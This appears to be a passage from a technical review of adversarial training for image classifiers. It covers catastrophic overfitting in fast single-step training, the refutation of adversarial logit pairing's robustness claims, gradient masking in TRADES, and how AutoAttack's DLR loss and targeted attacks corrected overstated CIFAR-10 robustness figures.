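| PGD | 51.33% | 32.22% | 50.49% | 3.52 | 1.00 |

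The ranking of methods depends heavily on ε. GAT and NuAT are among the most robust at 8/255, but NuAT begins to fail at 10/255 and GAT at 12/255. Adding the noise from N-FGSM fixes this. At 16/255, GAT's penalty with this noise scored 27.87% and NuAT's scored 29.19%.

The AutoAttack column also does not show some collapses, including those of plain FGSM, because it reports the best version of each network, which in these cases comes from before the collapse. According to Pan, 11 of the benchmark's CIFAR-10 runs collapsed at some point. Choosing the best version is a fair way to measure what a method can achieve, but not how reliably it trains.

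Selecting weights by PGD accuracy can also fail. The 2024 regularizer by Rocamora and colleagues averaged 47.19% under 50-step PGD but only 32.46% under AutoAttack, with a standard deviation of 25.27 points over three runs. Two runs near 47% and one near 3% would give those AutoAttack figures. If so, the PGD check used to select the weights did not detect an almost complete loss of robustness. In one of Pan's runs without the reset, PGD accuracy on validation images likewise stayed high after robustness on the test set had disappeared, a failure that a reset triggered by PGD accuracy cannot catch.

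### Failures on other data

Fixes that work on CIFAR-10 often fail on other datasets at the same budget. On CIFAR-100, NuAT scored 14.41% under AutoAttack and GAT 22.06%, compared with 26.90% for PGD training with weight averaging. On Tiny ImageNet, the two methods scored 10.20% and 11.33%, compared with 19.77%. Pan traced the problem with NuAT to the strength of its nuclear-norm penalty. His own method also collapsed on both datasets until he reduced that penalty.

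N-FGSM is less sensitive to the dataset, but it has failed too. On PathMNIST at 8/255, *SORA* measured 1.90% accuracy under AutoAttack for N-FGSM and 1.89% for AAER, which penalizes training examples whose loss decreases under attack. *SORA*'s adaptive steps reached 35.54%. The baselines used the best settings from their own papers, so poor tuning could explain part of the gap. However, a wider search found no settings that worked on PathMNIST without significantly reducing accuracy on other datasets such as CIFAR-10.

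The settings needed to prevent catastrophic overfitting also depend on the network and the training schedule. For a wider network at 16/255 on CIFAR-10, de Jorge and colleagues had to double the noise in N-FGSM. They found no competitive settings for GradAlign with that network on the SVHN house numbers at 6/255 or above. On a longer CIFAR-10 schedule at 8/255, they had to make GradAlign's penalty about three times as strong as usual to prevent the collapse.

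Even the ranking of the basic methods varies between experiments. On ImageNet at 6/255, de Jorge and colleagues measured a robust accuracy of 0.08% for plain FGSM and 16.49% for the random-start method, while Andriushchenko and Flammarion had found the reverse ranking. The two experiments resized images differently, and chance may also have played a part, so neither result is good evidence that one method is safer on ImageNet.

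In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training against $l_0$ Bounded Perturbations*, Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025) studied attacks that may change only a limited number of pixels. Single-step training also collapses against these attacks, because one gradient is a poor guide to which pixels to change. Repairs designed for other kinds of perturbation did not properly solve the problem, although training with several pixel budgets reduced it.

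### Does any repair match PGD training at lower cost?

At ε = 8/255, Pan's method roughly matched the baseline of PGD training with weight averaging. On CIFAR-10, its average accuracy under AutoAttack over four runs was within 0.1 points of the baseline's, and each run took about half as long. It was slightly ahead on CIFAR-100 (27.15% against 26.90%) and Tiny ImageNet (20.47% against 19.77%). The reset never took effect on those two datasets, so the results there are due to the penalties. Pan tuned the penalty strengths with small sweeps on each dataset, so the quarter-point lead on CIFAR-100 is weak evidence of an advantage. Pan also calculated that four runs without a collapse are consistent with a true collapse rate as high as 53%.

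LIET saves more time. Its robustness was within about half a point of PGD training's on all three datasets, and it took 33% to 40% of the time. It was less accurate on unaltered images, scoring 50.47% on CIFAR-100 compared with 57.62% for PGD training. Single-step methods are not always faster than PGD training. On Tiny ImageNet, GradAlign took about 26% longer and was 1.9 points less robust.

These times cover a single successful run. If a method takes half as long as PGD training, a second run to correct a collapse or find better settings cancels the saving. Pan's method saves time on CIFAR-10 only because the reset prevents collapse. The case for *SORA* also depends on avoiding extra runs, since it uses one set of hyperparameters for every dataset and network.

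*Fast adversarial training based on implicit sharpness aware regularization* (2026) reports 49.18% accuracy under 50-step PGD on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and training nearly three times as fast as PGD-based methods. That accuracy is not comparable with the AutoAttack scores, although the paper also used AutoAttack to check for gradient masking. In *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) still describe catastrophic overfitting as a frequent problem, and note that accuracy on unaltered images falls further as the perturbation budget grows.

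Single-step training also remains clearly weaker at larger budgets. At 16/255, N-FGSM was 4.6 points less robust than ten-step PGD training under the same PGD attack, and N-FGSM with NuAT's penalty was 3 points less robust. Adding GradAlign to two-step PGD training prevented its collapse at this budget and gave 29.80% robust accuracy, 3.4 points below ten-step training in the same experiment.

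## Logit pairing

Several repairs for single-step training, including GAT and NuAT, penalize a network for giving different outputs on an image and its altered copy. Kannan and colleagues had used a similar penalty in 2018 to strengthen multi-step training. They also wanted adversarial training to work on ImageNet, and they reported 27.9% accuracy under strong white-box attacks, where earlier defenses had kept less than 2%. Later that year, three researchers at MIT ran a longer attack on a network that Kannan and colleagues had released, and its accuracy fell to 0.6%. That left open whether the penalty helps when added to full adversarial training, and later tests had mixed results.

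### Three penalties on the logits

The main method, adversarial logit pairing, starts from adversarial training on mixed batches. For each of the m images in a batch, an attack makes an altered copy, and the network learns from both versions. The method then adds a penalty on the difference between their logits:

J + λ · (1/m) Σᵢ ‖f(xᵢ) − f(x̃ᵢ)‖²

J is the usual loss on the unaltered and altered images, f(xᵢ) is the list of logits for image i, x̃ᵢ is the altered copy, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Kannan and colleagues reasoned that ordinary adversarial training leaves out useful information. A photograph of a cat and its altered copy both carry the label "cat", but the loss doesn't reflect that the copy is more similar to this photograph than to photographs of other cats.

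Clean logit pairing needs no attack. It splits a batch of unaltered images into random pairs, most of which show different classes, and penalizes the difference between the two sets of logits:

J_clean + λ · (2/m) Σᵢ ‖f(xᵢ) − f(xᵢ₊ₘ⁄₂)‖²

The sum has m/2 terms, one for each pair. Kannan and colleagues included this version as a control, to separate the effect of the penalty from that of the adversarial examples. To their surprise, it gave high accuracy under attack on MNIST and SVHN. They guessed that it worked by making the logits smaller, so they also tried penalizing the size of each image's logits directly, which they called logit squeezing. Both methods also add random noise to the training images, and training with either takes about as long as training without a defense.

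Suppose an image belongs to the first of three classes, and λ is 0.5 in the adversarial penalty. The logits are (5, 1, 0) for the unaltered image and (2, 3, 1) for the altered copy, so the network misclassifies the copy. The differences are 3, −2 and −1, and their squares add up to 14, so the penalty adds 7 to the loss, compared with about 1.4 from the ordinary loss on the altered copy.

Training can reduce this penalty as intended, by making the network treat the copy more like the original, but it can also do so by shrinking every logit. Dividing them all by ten gives (0.5, 0.1, 0) and (0.2, 0.3, 0.1), which cuts the penalty's contribution from 7 to 0.07. The ordinary loss on the unaltered image rises by much less, from 0.02 to 0.82, and the network still misclassifies the copy. The penalty can also nearly disappear through gradient masking, in which the training attack fails to find the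 harmful copy and returns one with logits near (5, 1, 0).

Clean logit pairing depends even more on shrinking the logits. To classify images of a cat and a truck correctly, the network must give them different logits, so the penalty can be small only if all the logits are small.

### The ImageNet claim and its baseline

Kannan and colleagues trained Inception v3 on ImageNet for about six days, using 50 machines at a time and batches of 1,600 images. They trained it against a targeted attack, which moved each image towards a chosen wrong class. They then tested the network with eight kinds of single-step and multi-step targeted attack and reported its accuracy under the most harmful one. The attacks used at most 10 steps, each changing a pixel by at most 2/255. A pixel needs eight steps of that size to move from its original value to the edge of a 16/255 budget, so a ten-step attack has few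 steps left to correct its direction.

| Claimed white-box accuracy | PGD training, mixed batches | Adversarial logit pairing | Best cheap method |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 76.5/255 | 93.2% | 96.4% | 86.4% (squeezing) |
| SVHN, ε = 12/255 | 44.4% | 46.9% | 39.1% (clean pairing) |
| ImageNet, ε = 16/255 | 3.9% | 27.9% | – |

The 24-point gain on ImageNet was far larger than the gains on the other two datasets, partly because the baseline was weak. In *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018) trained plain 101-layer and 152-layer networks on PGD examples without logit pairing. At the same ε, their 101-layer network scored 49.7% under a ten-step targeted attack, while Kannan and colleagues had reported 30.2% for a 101-layer network with logit pairing. The 152-layer network scored 52.5% under ten steps and 39.2% under 2,000.

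The two groups' training differed in many ways. Xie and colleagues used 30 attack steps, larger batches and no unaltered images, and they caution that the comparison is between whole systems. Even so, PGD training can work on ImageNet without logit pairing, and the 3.9% baseline understated what it can achieve.

### A thousand attack steps

In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) first ran Kannan and colleagues' evaluation code with 100 PGD steps instead of the default 20, which greatly reduced the network's accuracy. They then wrote their own version of PGD and ran it for up to 1,000 steps, stopping earlier if it made no further progress. They kept the perturbation budget at 16/255.

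When the attack aimed at a random wrong class, the released network predicted that class for 98.6% of images and the correct class for 0.6%. An untargeted attack, which only has to cause a mistake, reduced accuracy to 0.1%, no better than guessing among 1,000 classes.

Engstrom and colleagues also objected that the method minimizes the loss on unaltered images as well as adversarial ones, which departs from the min–max problem of Mądry and colleagues. They objected to the targeted training examples too. A targeted attack lowers the loss for one wrong class instead of raising the loss for the correct class as far as possible. Suppose a network gives a photograph of a terrier a logit of 5 for its true breed, 4 for a similar breed and −3 for "fire engine". An attack aimed at "fire engine" has to close a gap of 8, while an untargeted attack only has to close the gap of 1 to the similar breed.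 Training on the "fire engine" attack may therefore leave the network likely to confuse the two breeds when attacked.

Kannan et al. had followed the advice of Athalye et al., who recommended targeted attacks for ImageNet because confusing two similar dog breeds is not a very meaningful error. Engstrom et al., whose group included Athalye, replied that the advice applied to evaluating attacks, not to training or to showing that a defense is secure, because resisting only targeted attacks is a weaker property.

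Neither departure necessarily makes the defense fail. Xie and colleagues also trained on targeted examples, and their networks kept substantial accuracy under a 2,000-step targeted attack, although the researchers did not report white-box results for untargeted attacks. Engstrom and colleagues identified ways the training attack could miss the worst case, but they did not retrain the network to find out which mattered.

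### What the loss surface looked like

Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss around individual test images to see why short attacks had failed. One axis followed the sign of the gradient, and the other a random direction in which each pixel moved up or down. Around some images, the network with logit pairing had a bumpier loss surface than an undefended network, with an area of low loss close to the original image. An attack that follows the gradient can get stuck on such a surface.

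They also tracked the loss during individual attacks. PGD generally needed more steps to fool the network trained with logit pairing than the undefended one, but at ε = 16/255 both ended with roughly 0% accuracy. These attacks are stronger evidence that logit pairing slowed PGD without stopping it than the plots are, since the plots show only two of the thousands of directions in input space.

Testing only one network also limited what could be concluded. According to the code page, *adversarial logit pairing analysis*, the tested network was a 50-layer residual network for ImageNet pictures reduced to 64 × 64 pixels. The 27.9% figure was for Inception v3. In private correspondence, Kannan and colleagues acknowledged the result but said their published figures came from different models, which they had not released and were still investigating.

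Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) wrote in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* that the tested network had trained on clean examples, so altered images affected its training only through the pairing penalty. Kannan and colleagues had mainly recommended combining pairing with mixed batches, in which the network also learns to classify the altered images correctly. The 0.6% result was therefore not a direct test of the recommended method.

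### Step sizes and restarts on three datasets

Mosbach and colleagues tested all three methods, with and without adversarial training, on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. They trained most of the networks themselves, because Kannan and colleagues had not released any with clean logit pairing or logit squeezing. For each dataset, they searched for the most effective PGD step size and number of steps, then repeated the attack from many random starting points. All results are for 1,000 test images.

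On MNIST, the first attack took 40 steps of size 2.55 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale, with a perturbation budget of 76.5. The network trained with logit squeezing kept 70.6% accuracy against it. With 200 steps of size 50, a single run of the attack reduced accuracy to 39.0%, and keeping the worst result from 10,000 random starts reduced it to 5.0%.

Large steps can help on a bumpy loss surface because they carry the attack over small peaks where shorter steps would stop. Restarts help when only a few starting points lead to an adversarial example. If one start in 1,000 succeeds, a single run fails 99.9% of the time, but the chance that 10,000 independent runs all fail is below 0.01%. Mosbach and colleagues plotted the final loss from 10,000 starts against a network with clean logit pairing, and for some digits only a small share of the runs reached a loss high enough to guarantee a mistake.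 In a similar earlier experiment by Mądry and colleagues on PGD-trained networks, the final losses were all close together.

In one run, SPSA, an attack that estimates the gradient by comparing losses at randomly shifted images instead of computing it directly, left the logit-squeezing network with 54.1% accuracy on MNIST. That was low enough to reveal a problem with the first PGD test, but far above the final 5.0%. Estimated gradients can also mislead an attack if the loss surface has many local peaks.

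The results below compare each network's accuracy under the first, default PGD attack with its accuracy under the strongest attack. The perturbation budget was 16/255 on both Tiny ImageNet and CIFAR-10, which is twice the usual budget for CIFAR-10. On Tiny ImageNet, evaluation attacks targeted a random wrong class, and training attacks targeted the least likely class.

| Training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet |
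|---|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% → 4.1% | 2.8% → 0.0% | 12.2% → 0.7% |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% → 5.0% | 27.0% → 1.7% | 12.8% → 0.8% |
| Unaltered images with adversarial pairing | 96.0% → 88.9% | 23.6% → 10.7% | 17.2% → 0.8% |
| Mixed batches | 95.6% → 88.2% | 18.6% → 7.3% | 25.1% → 9.4% |
| Mixed batches with adversarial pairing | 97.2% → 89.9% | 21.8% → 10.5% | 26.3% → 13.5% |
| Altered images only | 95.2% → 88.0% | 16.0% → 6.7% | 25.5% → 16.3% |
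| Altered images only with adversarial pairing | 96.6% → 85.7% | 19.0% → 6.4% | 25.4% → 16.5% |
| Released network, fine-tuned from ImageNet | – | – | 31.8% → 3.6% |

On Tiny ImageNet, the default attack would have led a developer to choose the wrong network. The network that Kannan and colleagues released scored highest under that attack, at 31.8%. Its score fell to 10.0% under 400 larger steps and to 3.6% with 100 restarts, below every network trained to classify adversarial images. The default attack was also misleading on CIFAR-10, where it ranked logit squeezing first even though that method had almost no robustness.

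The results also weaken the argument from loss-surface plots, because a distorted surface is a reason to attack harder but does not prove that the robustness is false. On MNIST, the network trained on unaltered images with adversarial pairing had a distorted surface, with a peak in the loss at the original image. It still kept 88.9% accuracy after 10,000 restarts, about as much as the networks with ordinary adversarial training.

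### Which claims collapsed and which shrank

Clean logit pairing and logit squeezing were supposed to make networks robust with almost no extra computation. When Mosbach and colleagues tested them on three datasets, no network trained with either method kept more than 5% accuracy under the strongest attack. Their reimplementations may not match the originals exactly, since logit squeezing scored 70.6% on MNIST under the default attack, while Kannan and colleagues had reported 86.4%. But differences in training are unlikely to explain failures that large and consistent.

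Adversarial logit pairing is harder to judge because its effect depends on the rest of the training. Without a classification loss on altered images, it failed on ImageNet and Tiny ImageNet but not on MNIST. On CIFAR-10 its accuracy was 10.7%, which is 3.4 points higher than training on mixed batches but still little protection.

Pairing raised accuracy under the strongest attack by 1.7 points on MNIST, 3.2 on CIFAR-10 and 4.1 on Tiny ImageNet when added to mixed batches. When added to training on altered images only, it lowered that accuracy by 2.3 points on MNIST and 0.3 on CIFAR-10, and raised it by 0.2 on Tiny ImageNet, where accuracy on unaltered images fell by 4.2 points. With 1,000 test images, differences of a point or two could easily be due to chance. The pattern suggests that pairing partly compensates for leaving half of a mixed batch unaltered, and adds little when every training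 image is adversarial.

Mosbach and colleagues also retrained some of the Tiny ImageNet networks on untargeted examples, which partly tests Engstrom and colleagues' objections. These accuracies are all for the strongest random-target attack.

| Training attack | Mixed batches | Mixed, with pairing | Altered only | Altered only, with pairing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least likely class | 9.4% | 13.5% | 16.3% | 16.5% |
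| Untargeted | 17.9% | 20.1% | 12.5% | – |

When batches mixed altered and unaltered images, using untargeted training examples raised robust accuracy from 9.4% to 17.9%, a much larger gain than pairing gave. This supports the objection to targeted training. But when batches contained only altered images, the untargeted attack gave a worse result, probably because it was too hard for the network to learn from. That network classified only 19.6% of unaltered images correctly.

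The objection to training on unaltered images has similarly mixed support. Removing them helped when the training attack was targeted and hurt when it was untargeted. The most robust network in these experiments was trained with pairing on batches that mixed unaltered images with untargeted adversarial examples. Pairing raised its accuracy under attack by 2.2 points but lowered its accuracy on unaltered images from 54.7% to 37.4%.

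Neither re-evaluation could include the Inception v3 network behind the 27.9% figure, so nobody has measured how far it would fall. The figure has little support, however, because the robustness of the two released networks collapsed and no gain over adversarial training in Mosbach and colleagues' tests came close to 24 points. Xie and colleagues described the claimed robustness as "subject to controversy" in 2018. Li, Liang and colleagues called logit pairing an abandoned approach in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024).

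### Why TRADES held up better

Abandoning logit pairing did not mean abandoning the idea of tying clean and adversarial outputs together. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, introduced TRADES, which became one of the standard forms of adversarial training. For image classifiers, its loss is:

L(θ, x, y) + β · max over δ in S of KL( p(x), p(x + δ) )

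Here p(x) is the network's list of class probabilities for x, and β is the weight of the second term. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero when they are identical. The first term rewards accuracy on unaltered images. The second keeps predictions from changing within the budget, which moves the boundaries between classes away from the training images.

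TRADES therefore shares the feature of logit pairing that Engstrom and colleagues first objected to, a loss on unaltered images. Altered images affect training only through the second term, much as in the released network that collapsed. The main difference is in how the attack finds the altered image. Adversarial logit pairing finds it by changing the loss for a class label, but then penalizes the distance between logits. TRADES searches for the change that makes the penalty itself as large as possible. If that search succeeds and the penalty is still small, no allowed change can alter the prediction much.

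The two penalties also measure different things. Adding 2 to all three logits in the earlier example would leave every probability unchanged, so the divergence would be zero, but the squared distance would be 12. For the original pair, (5, 1, 0) and (2, 3, 1), the divergence is about 1.27. Zhang and colleagues justify using the divergence with a theorem that bounds a network's error under attack in the two-class case, while logit pairing has no such guarantee. But the theorem assumes an exact inner maximum, which PGD may not find.

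Kannan and colleagues had tried virtual adversarial training, an older method for learning from unlabeled images. Like TRADES, it searches for the change that most increases the divergence and then penalizes that divergence. It improved on their PGD baseline on MNIST, but logit pairing scored higher at several settings, so they pursued pairing. They ranked the methods by accuracy under PGD, which can give the wrong order. In Mosbach and colleagues' MNIST results with altered images only, pairing was 1.4 points ahead under the default attack but 2.3 points behind under the strongest one.

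Zhang and colleagues tested TRADES on CIFAR-10 with β = 6 and a budget of 0.031 (almost exactly 8/255). Accuracy was 56.61% under 20 steps of PGD and 56.43% under 1,000. More steps had broken the released network with logit pairing, but they barely affected TRADES. Adding steps is only one way to strengthen an attack, so this result does not rule out gradient masking.

Li and colleagues showed that masking can occur. They trained TRADES networks on CIFAR-100 with β = 3, changing only the random seed. A normal run scored 24.4% under ten-step PGD and 20.3% under AutoAttack. Another run scored higher under PGD, at 28.7%, but only 10.4% under AutoAttack, about half the normal run's score. Most of this drop came from the gradient-free Square Attack, which alone reduced accuracy to 12.2%.

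They then trained ten networks at each of several settings. They counted a run as masked if its accuracy was at least 8 points higher under PGD than under Square Attack. With a learning rate of 0.1, the numbers of masked runs were as follows.

| Weight of the penalty | Batches of 128 | Batches of 256 | Batches of 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| β = 3 | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
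| β = 6 | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

Zhang and colleagues had used β = 6, batches of 128 and the same learning rate for their most robust CIFAR-10 network. With those settings, one run in ten was masked on CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes and is more prone to masking. Lowering the learning rate also helped. At a rate of 0.01, with β = 3 and batches of 128, none of ten runs was masked.

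Li and colleagues traced the problem to the penalty term. In one masked run, its gradient with respect to the weights rose sharply in certain batches just as the masking began, while the gradient of the ordinary loss stayed fairly steady. In some epochs, the network classified the altered training images more accurately than the unaltered ones, a warning sign also seen in single-step training. Some networks later recovered on their own, usually with a small drop in accuracy on unaltered training images. Li and colleagues propose prompting this recovery by adding random noise to the inputs whenever a measure of the attack's progress shows that the attack has stopped converging.

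## Changed losses, targets and example weights that misled the standard attack

TRADES changed the training loss, and its robustness usually held up. Other variants from 2019 and 2020 changed the loss, the labels or the weight of each training image, and their developers reported CIFAR-10 accuracy under attack 7 to 22 percentage points higher than with PGD training. They used plenty of attack steps, in one case 1,000 per image. But most of the tests followed the gradient of cross-entropy, the standard classification loss, which was unreliable for finding adversarial examples on these networks. Better attacks showed that the networks were less robust than PGD-trained ones.

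### How the cross-entropy gradient can vanish

The gradient formula that explains how labels leak also explains how an attack can stall. With the true class y written separately, it is:

∇ₓCE = −(1 − p_y) ∇ₓz_y + Σ pᵢ ∇ₓzᵢ

The sum runs over the incorrect classes. A step along this gradient lowers the logit of the true class and raises the logit of each incorrect class in proportion to that class's probability.

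With only two classes, the wrong class has probability 1 − p_y, so the formula becomes:

∇ₓCE = (1 − p_y) (∇ₓz_wrong − ∇ₓz_y), where 1 − p_y = 1 / (1 + eᵐ)

Here m is the margin, the true class's logit minus the other class's. A margin of 2 gives a factor of 0.119. Multiplying both logits by 10 raises the margin to 20 and reduces the factor to about 2 in a billion, while the difference in brackets grows only tenfold. The classifier still makes the same decision on every image, so it is no more robust.

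PGD uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so in exact arithmetic, scaling the gradient by a tiny positive factor would not affect the attack. But in the usual 32-bit format, a probability of 1 minus 2 billionths rounds to exactly 1, which removes the true class's term from the gradient. At a margin of a little over 100, the wrong class's probability also rounds to zero. The whole gradient is then zero, and PGD stays at its starting point however many steps it runs.

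Croce and Hein demonstrated the problem on a 2019 CIFAR-10 network by Atzmon and colleagues. They ran 100 steps of PGD after dividing the network's logits by 1, 10, 100 or 1,000. With the original logits, the gradient was zero for almost every pixel and the attack was ineffective. Simply dividing the logits made the measurement much more accurate. The original network's accuracy was 81.30% on unaltered images and still 79.67% under their improved version of PGD with cross-entropy. AutoAttack reduced it to 40.22%. Atzmon and colleagues had reported 43.17%, so their own evaluation had largely avoided this problem.

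### What AutoAttack does differently

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack so that users don't have to choose a step size, a scale for the logits or a target class. Its main component, Auto-PGD, starts with steps of 2ε, or 16 on the 0-to-255 scale at the usual CIFAR-10 budget. Each move combines three quarters of the new step with a quarter of the previous move. In a 100-step run, the attack checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the last check left the step size unchanged and the best loss has not improved since. After each halving, it returns to the point with the highest loss so far.

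Auto-PGD can maximize any loss. To remove the scale problem, Croce and Hein introduced the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

DLR = −(z_y − max over i ≠ y of zᵢ) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest logits. If the true class has a logit of 5 and the next two classes have 3 and 1, the loss is −2/4, or −0.5. Multiplying the logits by 10 gives −20/40, which is the same, and adding a constant to all of them changes nothing either. The loss becomes positive only when the network makes a mistake. The denominator skips the second-highest logit because including it would make the loss −1 for every correctly classified image, and the attack would have nothing to follow.

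Switching from cross-entropy to the new DLR loss strengthened the attack more than switching from fixed steps to Auto-PGD's automatic ones. On 43 networks, the most reliable fixed-step version of PGD left an average accuracy of 54.84% with cross-entropy and 50.47% with DLR. Auto-PGD left 54.00% and 48.53%, respectively.

AutoAttack also aims at particular wrong classes. An untargeted attack follows whichever classes score highest at the moment, and it can spend all its steps on one that it cannot reach within the budget. The targeted version replaces the highest wrong logit with that of a chosen class t:

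Targeted DLR = −(z_y − z_t) / (z₍₁₎ − (z₍₃₎ + z₍₄₎)/2)

On CIFAR-10, AutoAttack runs targeted Auto-PGD once for each of the nine wrong classes. It also runs Auto-PGD once with cross-entropy, along with two attacks of other kinds. FAB searches for the smallest change that crosses the boundary to each of the nine wrong classes. The gradient-free Square Attack tries up to 5,000 random changes. AutoAttack can also miss weaknesses, but targeted Auto-PGD rarely fails badly. On the networks without random components, it was never more than 12 points behind the best of the four attacks, while Auto-PGD with cross-entropy was up to 89 points behind.

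### Reported and corrected accuracy

Croce and Hein tested six networks from five variants whose papers had claimed a large advantage over PGD training. All figures are for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. The middle columns show Auto-PGD alone, with three different losses.

| Training method | Unaltered images | Reported | Cross-entropy | DLR | Targeted DLR | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 2017 | 87.14% | 47.04% | 44.75% | 46.03% | 44.28% | 44.04% |
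| Max-Mahalanobis loss with adversarial training | 80.89% | 55.0% | 57.07% | 44.56% | 43.50% | 43.48% |
| Feature scattering | 89.98% | 60.6% | 64.42% | 48.96% | 37.29% | 36.64% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 90.25% | 68.7% | 71.40% | 49.40% | 37.54% | 36.45% |
| Sensible adversarial learning | 91.51% | 57.23% | 56.64% | 48.41% | 35.93% | 34.22% |
| Bilateral, first network | 92.80% | 58.6% | 59.09% | 40.33% | 33.61% | 29.35% |
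| Bilateral, second network | 92.82% | 66.9% | 69.62% | 36.58% | 29.73% | 26.93% |

The network with the Max-Mahalanobis loss lost only its advantage over the baseline. The other five fell 7 to 17 points below the baseline, although none collapsed. They are 3 to 6 points more accurate than the 2017 network on unaltered images, so they trade robustness for ordinary accuracy.

Auto-PGD with cross-entropy left accuracy close to or above the reported figures. The original evaluations were therefore about as strong as a well-tuned cross-entropy attack, and more cross-entropy steps would not have exposed the problem.

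For their Max-Mahalanobis network, Pang and colleagues fixed a central point for each class in advance, with the points as far apart as possible, and trained the network to place each image near the point for its class. The columns show that replacing cross-entropy with DLR in the attack lowered this network's accuracy by 12.5 points, and that aiming at particular classes lowered it by only 1 more. The training loss added little robustness by itself. For a version without adversarial training, they reported 31.4% accuracy under attack, and Auto-PGD with cross-entropy left 89.48%, but AutoAttack left 0.00%.

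For feature scattering, changing the attack's loss lowered accuracy by 15.5 points, and adding targets lowered it by a further 11.7. Targeting also lowered accuracy by about 12 points for adversarial interpolation and sensible adversarial learning. The scale of the logits cannot explain the drop from targeting, because the DLR loss does not depend on scale with or without a target.

Later attacks barely changed the corrected figures. In *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack*, Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2022) measured robust accuracy of 36.31% for feature scattering, 36.21% for adversarial interpolation and 34.00% for sensible adversarial learning, all within 0.4 percentage points of AutoAttack's figures.

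### Training examples without a worst case

The methods in the table build their training examples in different ways, but most no longer search for the change that increases the classification loss the most.

Feature scattering alters all the images in a minibatch together, pushing the network's internal representations of them as far as possible from those of the originals. It measures how far apart the two sets are by optimal transport, which finds the matching between their points with the smallest total distance. The attack doesn't use the labels, which is meant to prevent label leaking. The network then trains on the altered images with smoothed labels, which move part of the probability from the true class to the others. A NeurIPS reviewer of *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks Using Feature Scattering-based Adversarial Training* (2019) welcomed the idea of altering images jointly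 but called the adversarial evaluation "suspect".

Adversarial interpolation moves each image towards another training image and changes its label too. Sensible adversarial learning stops altering an image once its loss passes a threshold.

Wang and Zhang, who also developed feature scattering, wanted bilateral adversarial training to be fast. It perturbs each training image from a random start, with a single step towards the most confusing class (the wrong class with the highest probability). They chose this design to avoid gradient masking and label leaking, and their tests suggested that it worked. A CIFAR-10 network trained on images perturbed this way, with ordinary labels, had 43.4% accuracy under 20-step PGD.

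The second half of the method alters the label. It takes some probability from the true class and divides it among the wrong classes, giving more to those that the network considers less likely:

y′ₖ = (ε_y / (n − 1)) · (vₖ − v_MC + γ) / (v̄ − v_MC + γ)

Here n is the number of classes, vₖ is −log pₖ, v_MC is vₖ for the most confusing class, v̄ is the average of vₖ over the wrong classes, and γ is a small constant such as 0.01. The amount moved, ε_y, is the largest that leaves the true class with at least nine times the share of any wrong class.

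Suppose there are four classes, and the network gives the true class 70% and the wrong classes 20%, 9% and 1%. The formula moves 12.4% of the label away from the true class. The class at 1% receives 9.7%, the class at 9% receives 2.6%, and the class at 20% receives 0.03%. Training on this label raises the probability of the least likely class and limits that of the most likely wrong class, so the wrong classes move towards equal probabilities. Once they are equal, the formula gives ordinary label smoothing. With CIFAR-10's ten classes, the label is then 50% for the true class and 5.6% for each of the others.

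Wang and Zhang chose this design because PGD-trained networks have small gradients. The squared length of the loss gradient averaged 3.8 for their PGD-trained network and 395.0 for an undefended one. They reasoned that gradient-based attacks will probably fail if gradients are extremely small, regardless of the number of steps. This is correct, but small gradients can result from gradient masking as well as from robustness.

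### Why the untargeted attacks missed the weakness

In *Imbalanced Gradients*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2020) proposed an explanation based on the gradient's direction instead of its size. An attack can fool a classifier by lowering the true class's logit, raising a wrong class's logit, or both. If the gradients for these two goals conflict, the larger one determines the attack's direction, even if that direction doesn't help fool the classifier.

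Their toy example has one input, at 0, which an attacker may move by up to 2 in either direction. Near 0, moving right lowers the true class's logit quickly but also lowers the other class's logit a little. An attack on the difference between the logits therefore goes right and ends at +2, where the classifier is still correct. An attack that maximized only the other class's logit would have gone left and found the adversarial example at −2.

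Ma and colleagues tested whether real networks behave this way by running 20-step PGD with four different objectives on the CIFAR-10 test images. Raising only the highest wrong logit was less effective than attacking the full margin against a PGD-trained network, as expected since it uses less information, but more effective against networks trained with feature scattering, adversarial interpolation, sensible adversarial learning and bilateral training. On those last four networks, cross-entropy gave almost the same results as lowering only the true class's logit. For one image on the adversarial interpolation network, the margin loss stayed flat in the direction that lowered the true logit and rose steeply in the opposite direction.

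Ma and colleagues identify label smoothing as a major cause, and the gradient formula suggests why. If a network learns to give 50% to the true class and 5.6% to each of nine wrong classes, the cross-entropy gradient is:

∇ₓCE = −0.5 ∇ₓz_y + 0.056 (∇ₓz₁ + … + ∇ₓz₉)

The factor of 0.5 is large enough to keep the gradient from vanishing. The difficulty is that the true class counts nine times as much as any single wrong class, and the nine wrong classes may pull in different directions, so the loss does not reliably steer the attack toward the class whose boundary is closest. A targeted attack avoids this by trying each wrong class in turn. This calculation is idealized because real networks do not match their labels exactly, but it fits both the results of Ma and colleagues and the large effect of targeting in AutoAttack.

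Wang and Zhang's own results also suggest that the labels raised measured accuracy. When they replaced ordinary labels with smoothed ones and altered the images in the same way as before, accuracy under 20-step PGD rose from 43.4% to 53.3%. With their own altered labels, it rose to 55.3%. Adding those altered labels to PGD training raised accuracy from 47.6% to 53.2%. Croce and Hein tested different networks, so these figures don't show how much of each gain was real.

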